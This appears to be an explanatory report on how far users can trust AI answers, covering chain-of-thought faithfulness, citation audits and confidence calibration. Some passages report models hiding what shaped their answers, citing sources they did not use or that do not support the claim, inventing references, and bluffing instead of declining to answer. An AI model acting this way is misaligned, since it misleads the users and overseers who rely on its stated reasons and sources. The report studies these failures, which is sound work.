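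The model probably didn't need its written reasoning to warn about warfarin and fluconazole, because the interaction is a textbook fact that a capable model can likely recall without working anything out. The paragraph about the liver enzyme therefore didn't have to play any part in the answer. If the doctor instead asked for a dose that depended on weight, kidney function and several other drugs, the model would be more likely to need its written calculation, and the doctor would have a better chance of finding the cause of a wrong dose by checking it. But the written reasoning might still omit a simple fact that had shifted the result, such as the patient's age.

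### What reaches the user's screen

Most of these rates come from full traces, which many users never see. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched the traces and the final replies of the 12 open models separately for words connected with the hints. Among 10,506 cases in which a model gave the hinted wrong answer, the words appeared as follows:

| Where hint-related words appeared | Share of cases |
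|---|---|
| Trace and reply | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 55.4% |
| Reply only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the reply would have seen a sign of the hint in about a third of cases. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B used hint-related words in 93% of its traces and in none of its 819 replies. Qwen3.5-27B left them out of the reply in only 19.6% of cases.

These figures may overstate the gap. The word list included "consistent" and "evaluation", which can easily appear in a long trace that never refers to the hint. The prompt also required the models to select exactly one answer, so a reply that gave only the letter would count as an omission.

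As described earlier, Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini show users at most a summary of the trace. The trace may already leave out what moved the answer, and the summary leaves out more. It could easily drop a passing remark that "the user's colleague suspects pneumonia." The rates for open models don't show how often summaries keep such a remark, and outside researchers can't measure this for a product that never releases the original trace.

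Even a full trace is hard to judge by reading. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026), a language model read traces from a Qwen3 model and tried to identify the unfaithful ones. It averaged 57.5% accuracy over five datasets, with faithful and unfaithful traces weighted equally, compared with 50% for guessing. A detector that used the Jacobian lens to read the model's internal activity reached 74.9%. A doctor could not use this detector, because it requires access to the model's internals and traces already labelled as faithful or unfaithful, which doctors don't have.

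The doctor also couldn't conclude that the answer was wrong just because the reasons were unfaithful. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) measured how much models relied on earlier parts of a trace that didn't logically support the next step or the answer. On mathematics and multi-step reasoning problems, this kind of unfaithfulness was only weakly or inconsistently linked with wrong answers. It was more consistently linked with the model's uncertainty, as measured by the probabilities the model assigned to its own words.

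## Audits of source references

A doctor can't compare a model's stated reasons with its computation, but can read the sources it cites. Auditors can do the same for thousands of answers without access to the model. They ask four questions about each citation, which can pass on some and fail on others. Suppose the answer about warfarin and fluconazole cites an article for its warning about bleeding.

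| Question | How the citation could fail |
|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | No journal ever published the article. |
| Does it support the sentence? | The article is real but covers a different antifungal. |
| Is it reliable? | The article supports the warning, but the company that sells a rival drug wrote it. |
| Did the model use it? | The model already knew about the interaction and picked the article because it agreed. |

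Whether a citation reflects how the model reached its answer depends partly on when the citation was added. Some models cite retrieved documents as they write, while other systems use a separate step to match sources to the finished answer. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, point out that citations added afterwards can't reflect how the model reached its answer. Citations written along with the answer may do so, but aren't guaranteed to.

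A model without a search tool can also write references from memory, in the same way that it writes everything else.

### Sources that don't exist

In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often models invent references when writing them from memory. They removed one reference from each of 69 passages in biomedical papers and asked the models to supply it without web search. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a paper that the researchers couldn't find in any of four databases. For the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%, largely because it declined to answer about half the time. When it did answer, it invented 21.3% of its references.

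References to real papers often contained mistakes too. Among those with a real title and a working identifier, only 51.7% had the right authors. In the rest, the first author was usually correct and the co-authors were invented. A doctor could still find such a paper, so this error does less harm than citing a paper that doesn't exist.

Invented references have also reached the medical literature. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarizes an audit, published in *The Lancet*, of about 2.5 million biomedical papers. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 had a fabricated reference, and by early 2026, one in 277 did.

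Web search reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested links from ten systems, including two research agents, which run many searches and write a long report. Depending on the system, 5–18% of links didn't open. The researchers looked up the dead links in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. For 3–13% of all links, it had no record of the page, which suggests the page never existed. The archive is incomplete, so some of these pages may have been real.

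In a separate test on questions from experts in 32 fields, 17.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links on healthcare and medicine didn't open, compared with 4.0% in mathematics. Rao and colleagues then gave three models a simple tool for checking links, so they could replace the dead ones before answering. The share of dead links fell below 1% for all three, so developers have little excuse for showing users links that don't work.

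Rao and colleagues recall the 2023 case *Mata v. Avianca*, which led to sanctions against a New York lawyer whose brief cited cases that ChatGPT had made up. According to *Hallucination Detector* (2026), even commercial legal tools that search a database first, and that vendors have marketed as hallucination-free, still invent case citations.

### Citation precision and recall

To measure support, auditors usually report two numbers. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the sentence they follow. Citation recall is the share of sentences that have full support from their citations. Here is a made-up audit of a five-sentence answer:

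| Sentence | Citations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fluconazole slows the enzyme that clears warfarin. | Article A | A supports it |
| 2. Taking both drugs raises the risk of bleeding. | Articles A and B | Both support it |
| 3. The effect usually appears within a week. | Article B | B doesn't mention timing |
| 4. The patient may need a lower dose of warfarin. | None | No support |
| 5. A blood test will show whether the new dose is right. | None | No support |

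The answer has four citations, counting each use of an article separately, and three of them support the sentence they are attached to. Precision is therefore 3 ÷ 4, or 75%. Only sentences 1 and 2 have full support, so recall is 2 ÷ 5, or 40%.

A system could raise its precision to 100% by deleting the citation in sentence 3, but recall would stay at 40%. The doctor would still have no source for the advice about the dose, which is the part most likely to change the treatment. Neither number measures whether a sentence is true, so sentences 4 and 5 may still be good advice.

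Auditors also have to decide which sentences need a citation. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training research agents, exempts introductory phrases, transitions and summaries of claims that already have citations. An auditor who counted those sentences would report lower citation recall for the same answer.

### Whether the sources support the answers

Research agents give more citations than most systems, but many of their sources don't support the facts attributed to them. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models with web search on 130 research questions. Software extracted each claim with its citation and opened the link. A language model then judged whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the specific facts.

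For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on topic. But the pages supported only 39–77% of the claims. GPT-5.4's links all worked and 93.7% of the pages were relevant, yet just 47.7% of its claims had support. A reader who glanced at one of the linked pages would probably have been reassured, and would have noticed a problem only by looking for the specific fact.

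When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers suggest that models mix up facts when combining many pages.

These scores may be too low. The software applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including any that the model may not have meant it to cover. The judge also counted a claim as unsupported when it was uncertain. Language models make mistakes as judges, too. In early work on SourceCheckup, an automated system for auditing medical citations, GPT-4 agreed with a panel of doctors 88% of the time. The published study, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), concluded that models had significant limitations in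 providing trustworthy medical references, and doctors' independent assessments supported its results.

AI answers can become more accurate while their linked sources support them less often. For the *New York Times*, the AI company Oumi analysed AI Overviews, the summaries Google displays above its search results, across 4,326 searches. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, 85% of the summaries were correct with Google's Gemini 2 model and 91% with Gemini 3. But the share of correct answers that the linked pages didn't fully support rose from 37% to 56%. By these figures, the share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% to 40%. Google said the study had "serious holes".

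Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*, reports a much lower figure from another analysis of AI Overviews, in which one claim in nine lacked support. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Oumi counted answers and the other analysis counted claims. If an answer made seven claims, and each had an independent one-in-nine chance of lacking support, the chance of at least one unsupported claim would be 1 − (8/9)⁷, or 56%. This is only a rough comparison, because real errors probably cluster in some answers. Still, readers need to know what an auditor counted before judging whether a rate is high or low.

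The most extensive evidence for news comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, produced as a follow-up to an earlier BBC study. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and a significant problem with sources in 31%. Source problems included attributing a false claim to a news organization that hadn't made it. The rate of significant source problems was 72% for Gemini and below 25% for each of the others.

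The number of citations is a poor guide to quality. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared six chatbots and found no significant link between how often they cited sources and how often they were right. GPT-5 cited sources in 97.8% of its answers and was right 85.0% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro cited them in 84.7% and was right 93.7% of the time.

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* found weak support as early as 2023, when people checked the citations of early AI search engines. Precision, the share of citations that supported their statements, averaged 74.5%. Recall, the share of statements needing citations that were fully supported by them, was 58.7% for Bing Chat and 67.6% for NeevaAI. Comparing these figures with the later audits can't establish whether citations have improved, because those audits used different questions, different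 judges and, for the research agents, much longer answers.

### Which sources the systems choose

A source can fully support a claim and still be a poor reason to believe it. *Sources of Truth* (Nguyen, Noorily et al., 2026) classified 15,942 citations that ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews gave in response to mental health questions. For questions in English, 22.6% of citations were to government sites, 22.6% to commercial health sites and 21.6% to academic sites.

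The mix of cited sources depended on the question. Academic sources made up 56.9% of citations on how well treatments work. Commercial sites such as GoodRx and drugs.com had their largest share, 33.7%, on questions about medications, where companies arguably have the most to gain from the answers. Adding "List your Sources" to the question hardly changed the mix. Nguyen and colleagues classified websites by owner without checking the pages themselves, so the study can't show how many of the commercial pages were wrong.

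A site's name can also mislead readers about who runs it. NewsGuard, which sells reliability ratings for news sites, examined 168 chatbot answers about US elections. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2% of the answers cited at least one partisan site designed to look like local news, and only one answer identified such a site as partisan. Checking whether the cited pages supported the answers wouldn't have revealed that the sites were partisan.

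Standard search results have some of the same weaknesses. The Decoder reports that Facebook and Reddit were the second and fourth most common sources in AI Overviews in Oumi's analysis. But Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) found that Wikipedia, YouTube and Reddit together made up 15% of the sources in AI summaries and 17% of those in standard results.

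### Whether the model used the source

Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also helped cause the model to make it. Suppose a model writes that Berlin is the capital of Germany based only on its training, then cites a retrieved page that supports the statement. They call this post-rationalization. The citation is correct but unfaithful, and it looks exactly like a faithful one.

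Researchers tested whether Command R+, a model trained to answer from retrieved documents, would cite a document that merely shared some words with its answer. They copied a few words from one of the model's answers into a document that didn't otherwise support the answer, then asked the question again. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases if the document was random, in 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and in 55% if the model had previously cited it for something else.

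Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. In one example, the model named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. When they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary, even though the article about Ledger was still available.

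They also added a control, which the original test lacked. A document that a model already cites for another sentence will usually stay in the answer with or without the added words, so the 55% figure is weak evidence of their effect. Adding words to relevant but uncited documents did move citations, for 9–15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia and 2.9% on a set based on web pages. These rates are far below 57%, but the model and the scoring were also different. Three search agents trained from the same model, with rewards for correct answers, were no more faithful.

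These tests show that a model may choose a citation by matching words. They don't show where the answer came from, since the model could have learned about Ledger from the article and then cited the cartoon.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested more directly where answers came from. They found a fact, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages, changed it throughout the passages and asked again. A model that repeated the original fact must have used its memory. Across six small open models, this happened for 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims tested. In the four larger models, 89–100% of the claims from memory still carried a citation, about the same as for claims from the passages.

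The rate depends on how believable the change is. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, it was 4.6% when the researchers moved dates by 2 to 5 years and 16.3% when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. These figures don't show how often the model relies on memory in ordinary use, where the passages usually agree with its memory and so give it less reason to reject them.

Abbas and colleagues also found that standard software for checking whether a source supports a claim did no better than chance at identifying claims the model had made from memory. They argue that this is unavoidable because a model answering from memory selects a source that agrees with its answer. That is true in ordinary use, but in their experiment the cited passages gave a different date from the answer, and a checker that compared dates carefully could have caught the mismatch. The result is therefore partly due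 to a weak checker.

Documents that an answer doesn't cite may also influence it. *ProvenAI* (2026) describes an answer whose citations passed an audit perfectly. The researchers then removed each of the ten retrieved documents in turn. Removing any one of seven uncited documents changed the answer or its citations, while one of the cited documents had little influence.

Whether the model read the cited article matters little to a doctor who only wants to check the claim. If a sound article shows that fluconazole raises the risk of bleeding with warfarin, the doctor can rely on it either way.

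Someone who wants to know why a model gave its answer needs to know whether it relied on the source it cited or on what it learned in training. Suppose a hospital's model gives a warning and cites a journal article in the system's database. The journal later retracts the article, and the hospital deletes it. The warning may disappear or change if the model relied on the article, but if the model relied on its training, it may repeat the warning with a different citation. In that case, a hospital that blamed the article for a wrong answer would not have fixed the cause by deleting it.

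### How often people open the sources

Sources can help people check an answer only if people open them. In March 2025, Pew Research Center tracked the web browsing of 900 US adults, with their consent. The participants made 68,879 different Google searches, and about 18% of these produced an AI summary. Participants clicked on a source in the summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one.

People also clicked on ordinary search results less often when there was a summary (8% of visits) than when there wasn't (15%). Different kinds of searches could explain part of this gap, because questions and longer searches were more likely to produce summaries. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed the same data in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* and found that the gap remained after they accounted for the type of search and differences between people. The study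 was observational, so it can't prove that the summaries caused the gap.

The 1% figure is approximate. The researchers collected the summaries by rerunning the searches in April, by which time some sources may have changed, and they counted only the first three links in each summary. Most Google searches also have little at stake, and a doctor deciding on a dose may be more careful.

People asked to judge an answer don't necessarily open its sources. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to assess the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The click rate was highest for ChatGPT, at about 12%. Students more often hovered over a reference to see a preview, but the hover rate was below 25% for every chatbot. Average satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for some systems with poor references. The study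 is weak evidence about professionals because it involved only 12 students and general-knowledge questions. Click records also don't measure whether sources improve people's judgement. Testing that requires experiments that vary access to sources.

### Evidence that the system left out

Suppose five trials have tested a drug. Two found that it works, and three larger ones found that it doesn't. A system answers that the drug works and cites only the two favourable trials. Both trials exist, appeared in good journals and support the sentence, and the model read them before answering. Citation precision and recall are 100%, but the answer is misleading because it leaves out the three larger trials.

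An audit that starts from the citations can't detect this. Systems that write an answer first and then search for sources may be especially prone to it, because a search for documents that match an answer tends to return documents that agree with it.

With a list of everything the system retrieved, an auditor could see whether it had found the three unfavourable trials and ignored them. Users don't normally get such a list, and *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) reviews evidence that the citations on screen are not a complete record of what a system found. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (2026) used records of ChatGPT's web searches to identify the pages it retrieved and the ones it cited.

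If the search never found those trials, they wouldn't be in the records either. The auditor would have to search the literature independently, as researchers do for a systematic review, and compare the results with the answer. That takes far more work than opening the links, and a doctor with a patient waiting wouldn't have time for it.

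## Measurements of confidence indicators

A confidence indicator is meant to show reliably which AI answers are doubtful, so that a doctor who can't check every answer can check only those. Whether it works depends partly on where the number comes from.

### Four ways to get a number

The first way to measure confidence is to calculate it from the model's token probabilities, which is simple when the answer is one word. If the model gives "warn" a probability of 97%, the software reports 97%. In a longer answer, the probabilities also reflect the choice of wording. A model may put all its probability on answers that say fluconazole raises the risk of bleeding, but split it between "raises" and "increases". To avoid this, software can show the model its own answer, ask whether the answer is true, and read the probability of "true".

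The second way is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that this number deserves little trust because it is more generated text. Models learn from their training text how people express confidence, but not how often those people are right.

The third way is to ask the same question several times and count how often the replies agree. If 8 out of 10 replies recommend a lower dose, the confidence is 80%. When the answers are numbers, software can find the largest share of replies that fall close together, as in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026). Ten replies cost about ten times as much as one. Repetition can't expose a mistake the model makes every time. If the model learned the wrong dose in training, all ten replies may agree on it.

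The fourth way is to train a separate predictor on past answers that people have marked right or wrong. The predictor can use the model's activations, which seem to contain better information than the model's own statements. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a direction in the activations that gave a well-calibrated estimate of whether an answer was right. The model's stated confidence followed a different direction, almost at right angles to the first, so the two were nearly unrelated.

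Someone using a closed chat product can ask the model to state its confidence as a number, or repeat the question and compare the answers. Token probabilities are often unavailable for the leading commercial models (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *ConfidenceBench*), and the provider does not share the activations. A hospital could still train its own predictor on the text of questions and answers if its staff had marked enough of the answers as right or wrong.

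Decision models, a new kind of closed product, pick from a fixed set of options and return a probability for each. *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Saha, 2026) lists versions from companies including Perplexity, Cloudflare and OpenAI. Such a model could answer "Is this message urgent?" with "yes, 85%", but it can't write a paragraph of medical advice.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the rate of correct answers. If a system is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is the tendency to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

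Suppose three systems each answer the same 100 questions and get 80 right. System A assigns 80% confidence to every answer. System B assigns 95% confidence to 80 of its answers, of which 76 are right, and 20% to the other 20, of which 4 are right. System C sorts its answers into the same two groups as B but assigns them 99% and 90% confidence.

| System | Calibration error | Discrimination | Errors found by checking the 20 least confident answers |
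|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 4 (on average) |
| B | 0 | 0.875 | 16 |
| C | 0.172 | 0.875 | 16 |

To get the calibration error, researchers group the answers by stated confidence and compute

Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

For C, this is 0.8 × |0.95 − 0.99| + 0.2 × |0.20 − 0.90| = 0.172. Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

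System A is perfectly calibrated, so a hospital can use its "80%" to see how often the system is wrong overall, which may help it decide whether to use the system. But the figure doesn't help a doctor judge whether a particular answer is one of the 20 in 100 that are wrong. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the same kind of case to warn against measuring calibration alone.

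System C has the opposite problem. Only 20% of its "90%" answers are right, but someone who discovers this can correct the label to "20%". Relabelling can't fix System A, because all of its answers carry the same number. A buyer should therefore ask about discrimination too when a developer reports only a calibration error.

### How well models state their confidence

ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to answer 200 multiple-choice questions and state the probability that each answer was right. The questions covered spatial puzzles, precise calculations, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. The researchers wrote the questions themselves and kept them private, so models couldn't have seen them in training.

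They graded the models by the Brier score, the average of

(stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Someone who guesses among four options and honestly says "25%" scores 0.1875 on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best scores, both 0.103. Five of the 15 models did worse than honest guessing, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last with 0.367. Google had released it more recently than several models that beat it, so a newer model isn't necessarily better calibrated.

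The Brier score combines accuracy, calibration and discrimination. In the example above, A scores 0.16, B scores 0.07 and C scores 0.17, slightly worse than A despite C's much better discrimination. A model can score fairly well by answering most questions correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7% of the questions correctly. If its stated confidence had been 82.7% for every answer, it would have scored about 0.143. Its actual score of 0.103 is clearly better, so its stated confidence carried some information about individual answers.

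ffrench-Constant and colleagues also tested one volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question. The volunteer got only 70.5% right but scored 0.105, almost the same as the best models. Saying "70.5%" every time would have given a score of about 0.208, so the volunteer's judgement of when to be confident halved the score, while Gemini's reduced it by just over a quarter. One person is too few to represent people in general. The result does suggest that the best models matched the volunteer mainly by knowing more, and less by recognizing their own mistakes.

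The better models were often too cautious about unknowable facts. They usually gave 25% confidence, but their guesses were right considerably more often than that. This harms a user much less than overconfidence would, since the user only checks some answers that turn out to be right.

Newer models have since overtaken all of these, and multiple-choice questions are easier to score than advice. Results are worse for small models, which a hospital might run on its own computers to protect patient data. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong. The spread of their token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) therefore treats this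 stated confidence as an invalid measurement that developers should discard rather than recalibrate. The finding applies when someone only asks for a number, and more structured questions might get better results.

### How often leading models guess

Declining to answer is the simplest confidence indicator. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures it with a set of 3,000 private questions on subjects that include health, law and business. The models answer from memory, without web search. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines what it calls the hallucination rate as

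wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted)

The rate excludes questions that the model answers correctly. It measures how often the model gives a wrong answer to the remaining questions instead of responding that it doesn't know.

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported that the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum reasoning effort. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort and 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort. The rate for Gemini 4 Argon, also at high effort, was 4%.

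A rate of 59% doesn't mean that most of a model's answers are false. The test also reports accuracy and a net score, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so anyone can work out what happened in 100 typical questions. Here are the approximate results for Argon and for Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model in the test:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
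|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum effort) | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high effort) | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |

Of the answers that were simply right or wrong, about 13% of Fable's were wrong (12 out of 91), compared with 4% of Argon's (2 out of 50). But Argon was cautious and left about half the questions without a full answer, including many that Fable got right.

The rate also depends on the questions. Argon scored 15% on an earlier version of the test, a month before it scored 4%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Between the two versions, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy or were public, and corrected ambiguous ones. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only fell from 51% to 50%. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports a rate of 81% for GPT-5 on the original test in late 2025, but the changes to the questions make it hard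 to tell how much of the later decline is real.

Other measures are also called hallucination rates. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra first gave a rate of 4.2%, which OpenAI changed to 2% the same day. Artificial Analysis put the model's rate at 51%. A buyer who compared OpenAI's 2% with Argon's 4% would be comparing two different measures.

### Why training can reward guessing

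Most tests of AI models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 20% chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models keep guessing because developers train and select them to do well on such tests. The paper compares the models to students who bluff in an exam because a blank answer can't score.

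Kalai and colleagues trace some false answers to an earlier stage, when a model learns to predict text. A model can learn grammar from patterns in the text, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday that way. They expect a model to get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong after this stage if a fifth of the birthdays in its training text appear only once. Later training could teach the model to decline such questions, but not if declining earns no credit on the tests.

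They propose telling the model how much a mistake will cost. To make it answer only when its confidence is above some threshold t, the test should subtract

t ÷ (1 − t)

points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 50%, a mistake costs 1 point, and with a threshold of 90% it costs 9. At exactly 90% confidence, the expected gain of 0.9 × 1 equals the expected loss of 0.1 × 9, so answering pays only above that level.

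Artificial Analysis' net score matches the 50% threshold, since a wrong answer cancels out a right one. By that score, Fable beats Argon by 67 to 46. If each mistake lost 9 points, as it might for drug doses, Fable would score 79 − 108 = −29 and Argon 48 − 18 = 30. Argon scores higher once the penalty exceeds about three points, so no single ranking of models can suit both quizzes and drug dosing. This comparison is a little unfair to Fable, which wasn't answering under the larger penalty and might have declined more often if it had been.

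Some tests now reward honest confidence. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) changed its main score for decision models. Artificial Analysis gives the formula for each question as

50 × [1 + c − (p − c)²]

where p is the probability that the model gives its chosen answer, and c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A wrong answer scores 9.5 points at 90% confidence and 45.5 at 30%. A model does best on average by reporting its true chance of being right. Whether developers will train their models for such scores is another matter, since customers also like answers.

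### How people read confidence

A well-calibrated confidence score can still fail to inform users who never see it or who misunderstand it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) compared the internal confidence of GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now old models, with people's confidence in the models' answers. The researchers calculated internal confidence from each model's token probabilities. Participants saw only the answer and an explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right.

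The models' internal confidence had a discrimination score of about 0.75 to 0.78, while participants' confidence scored only 0.59 to 0.60, slightly better than chance. Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. The token probabilities held useful information about which answers were wrong, but most of it did not reach participants through the explanations.

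In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording and length of the explanations. Participants trusted answers that began "I am sure" the most, followed by "I am somewhat sure" and then "I am not sure". They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". The extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination scores did not differ meaningfully between long explanations (0.54) and the bare statement (0.57). A doctor might similarly find the warfarin answer more convincing because of the paragraph about the liver enzyme, whether or not the warning is correct.

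The researchers then selected the cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, such as "I am not sure" on an answer with low probability. In these cases, participants' confidence was better calibrated and better distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones. This was a simulation based on existing responses, but a developer with access to token probabilities could build a system that matches its wording to its confidence.

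Matching the wording to the model's confidence helped participants judge the AI better, but it didn't make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. Most participants lacked expertise in the subjects. When participants overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to the same questions were right 39% of the time. Knowing that an answer is doubtful is of limited use to someone who can't find a better one. Steyvers and colleagues had asked participants not to look up answers to the short-answer questions, whereas a doctor who sees "I am not sure" can call a pharmacist.

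An earlier experiment had a similar result. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, had people use an AI system to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants who saw the system's confidence followed its predictions more when the confidence was high and less when it was low. Their own predictions weren't more accurate overall, perhaps because people and the system tended to struggle with the same cases.

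*"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which 404 people answered medical questions with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers included first-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with it less and got more questions right, apparently because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects, which were not statistically significant. The choice between phrases that mean nearly the same thing may therefore matter, and a company that wants its product to sound authoritative has a reason to choose the impersonal one.

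People who know a subject well may hardly use a confidence score. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 23 experienced trivia players in tournaments where each team had two AI teammates. On the team questions, the players first agreed on a guess, then saw each AI's answer with a confidence score and an explanation. An observer watched the recordings and noted what the players relied on when they revised their guesses.

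| What the team relied on | Share of decisions | How often the result was right |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between AIs | 54.8% | 100% |
| Players' own knowledge | 35.0% | 92.4% |
| AI confidence score | 2.2% | 52.3% |

One problem was that the AI systems used the confidence scale differently. Asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine, one AI said carbon with 93% confidence and the other said nitrogen, the right answer, with 87%. A team that followed the higher score would have been wrong, so the players had good reason to ignore the scores. A hospital that uses AI tools from several vendors could face the same problem.

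When both AIs gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned a correct guess more than 10% of the time. The study was observational, and few decisions relied on the scores, so the 52.3% figure is rough. Gor and colleagues can't say how the same players would have used well-calibrated scores.

### When a number can be trusted

A confidence figure describes a group of cases, so its meaning depends on which cases are in the group. Suppose a system gets 95% of routine drug questions right and 65% of questions about rare drugs. At a clinic where 90% of questions are routine, it is right 92% of the time, so a label of "92%" on every answer is perfectly calibrated. At a specialist hospital where half the questions concern rare drugs, the same system is right only 80% of the time, and the label is 12 points too high. Even at the clinic, the label is 27 points too high for questions about rare drugs.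 A hospital should therefore measure accuracy on its own questions and report the important groups separately.

Checking a confidence indicator requires finding out which answers were right, and everyday practice often doesn't reveal this. If a doctor lowers the warfarin dose after a warning and the patient doesn't bleed, the warning may have prevented the bleeding or may have been unnecessary. A lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Complaints aren't enough, because users don't notice every mistake. A hospital could have pharmacists review a random sample of answers, including those that nobody questioned. If they checked 100 answers and found 90 right, the true rate would probably be within about 6 points of 90%. With 1,000 answers, the margin would be about 2 points.

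The hospital can then correct the displayed numbers. One common method, temperature scaling, uses the checked answers to choose a single value T and divides the logarithm of the odds by it. If T is 2, the new odds are the square root of the old ones, so a confidence of 99% (odds of 99 to 1) becomes about 91%, and 90% becomes 75%. The correction makes the numbers less extreme but keeps their order, so it improves calibration without improving discrimination. Another method, conformal prediction, replaces the single answer with a list of possible answers, long enough to include the right one a chosen share of the time, such as 90%.

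Both corrections assume that new cases resemble the checked ones. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* cites evidence that models' own confidence estimates also become less reliable when the cases change. The phrasing of a question can affect these estimates too. One Artificial Analysis test reorders the options in 120 questions, or turns a yes/no question into its negative, and checks whether the model's probabilities stay the same. A hospital can run a similar test on its own questions without knowing the right answers.

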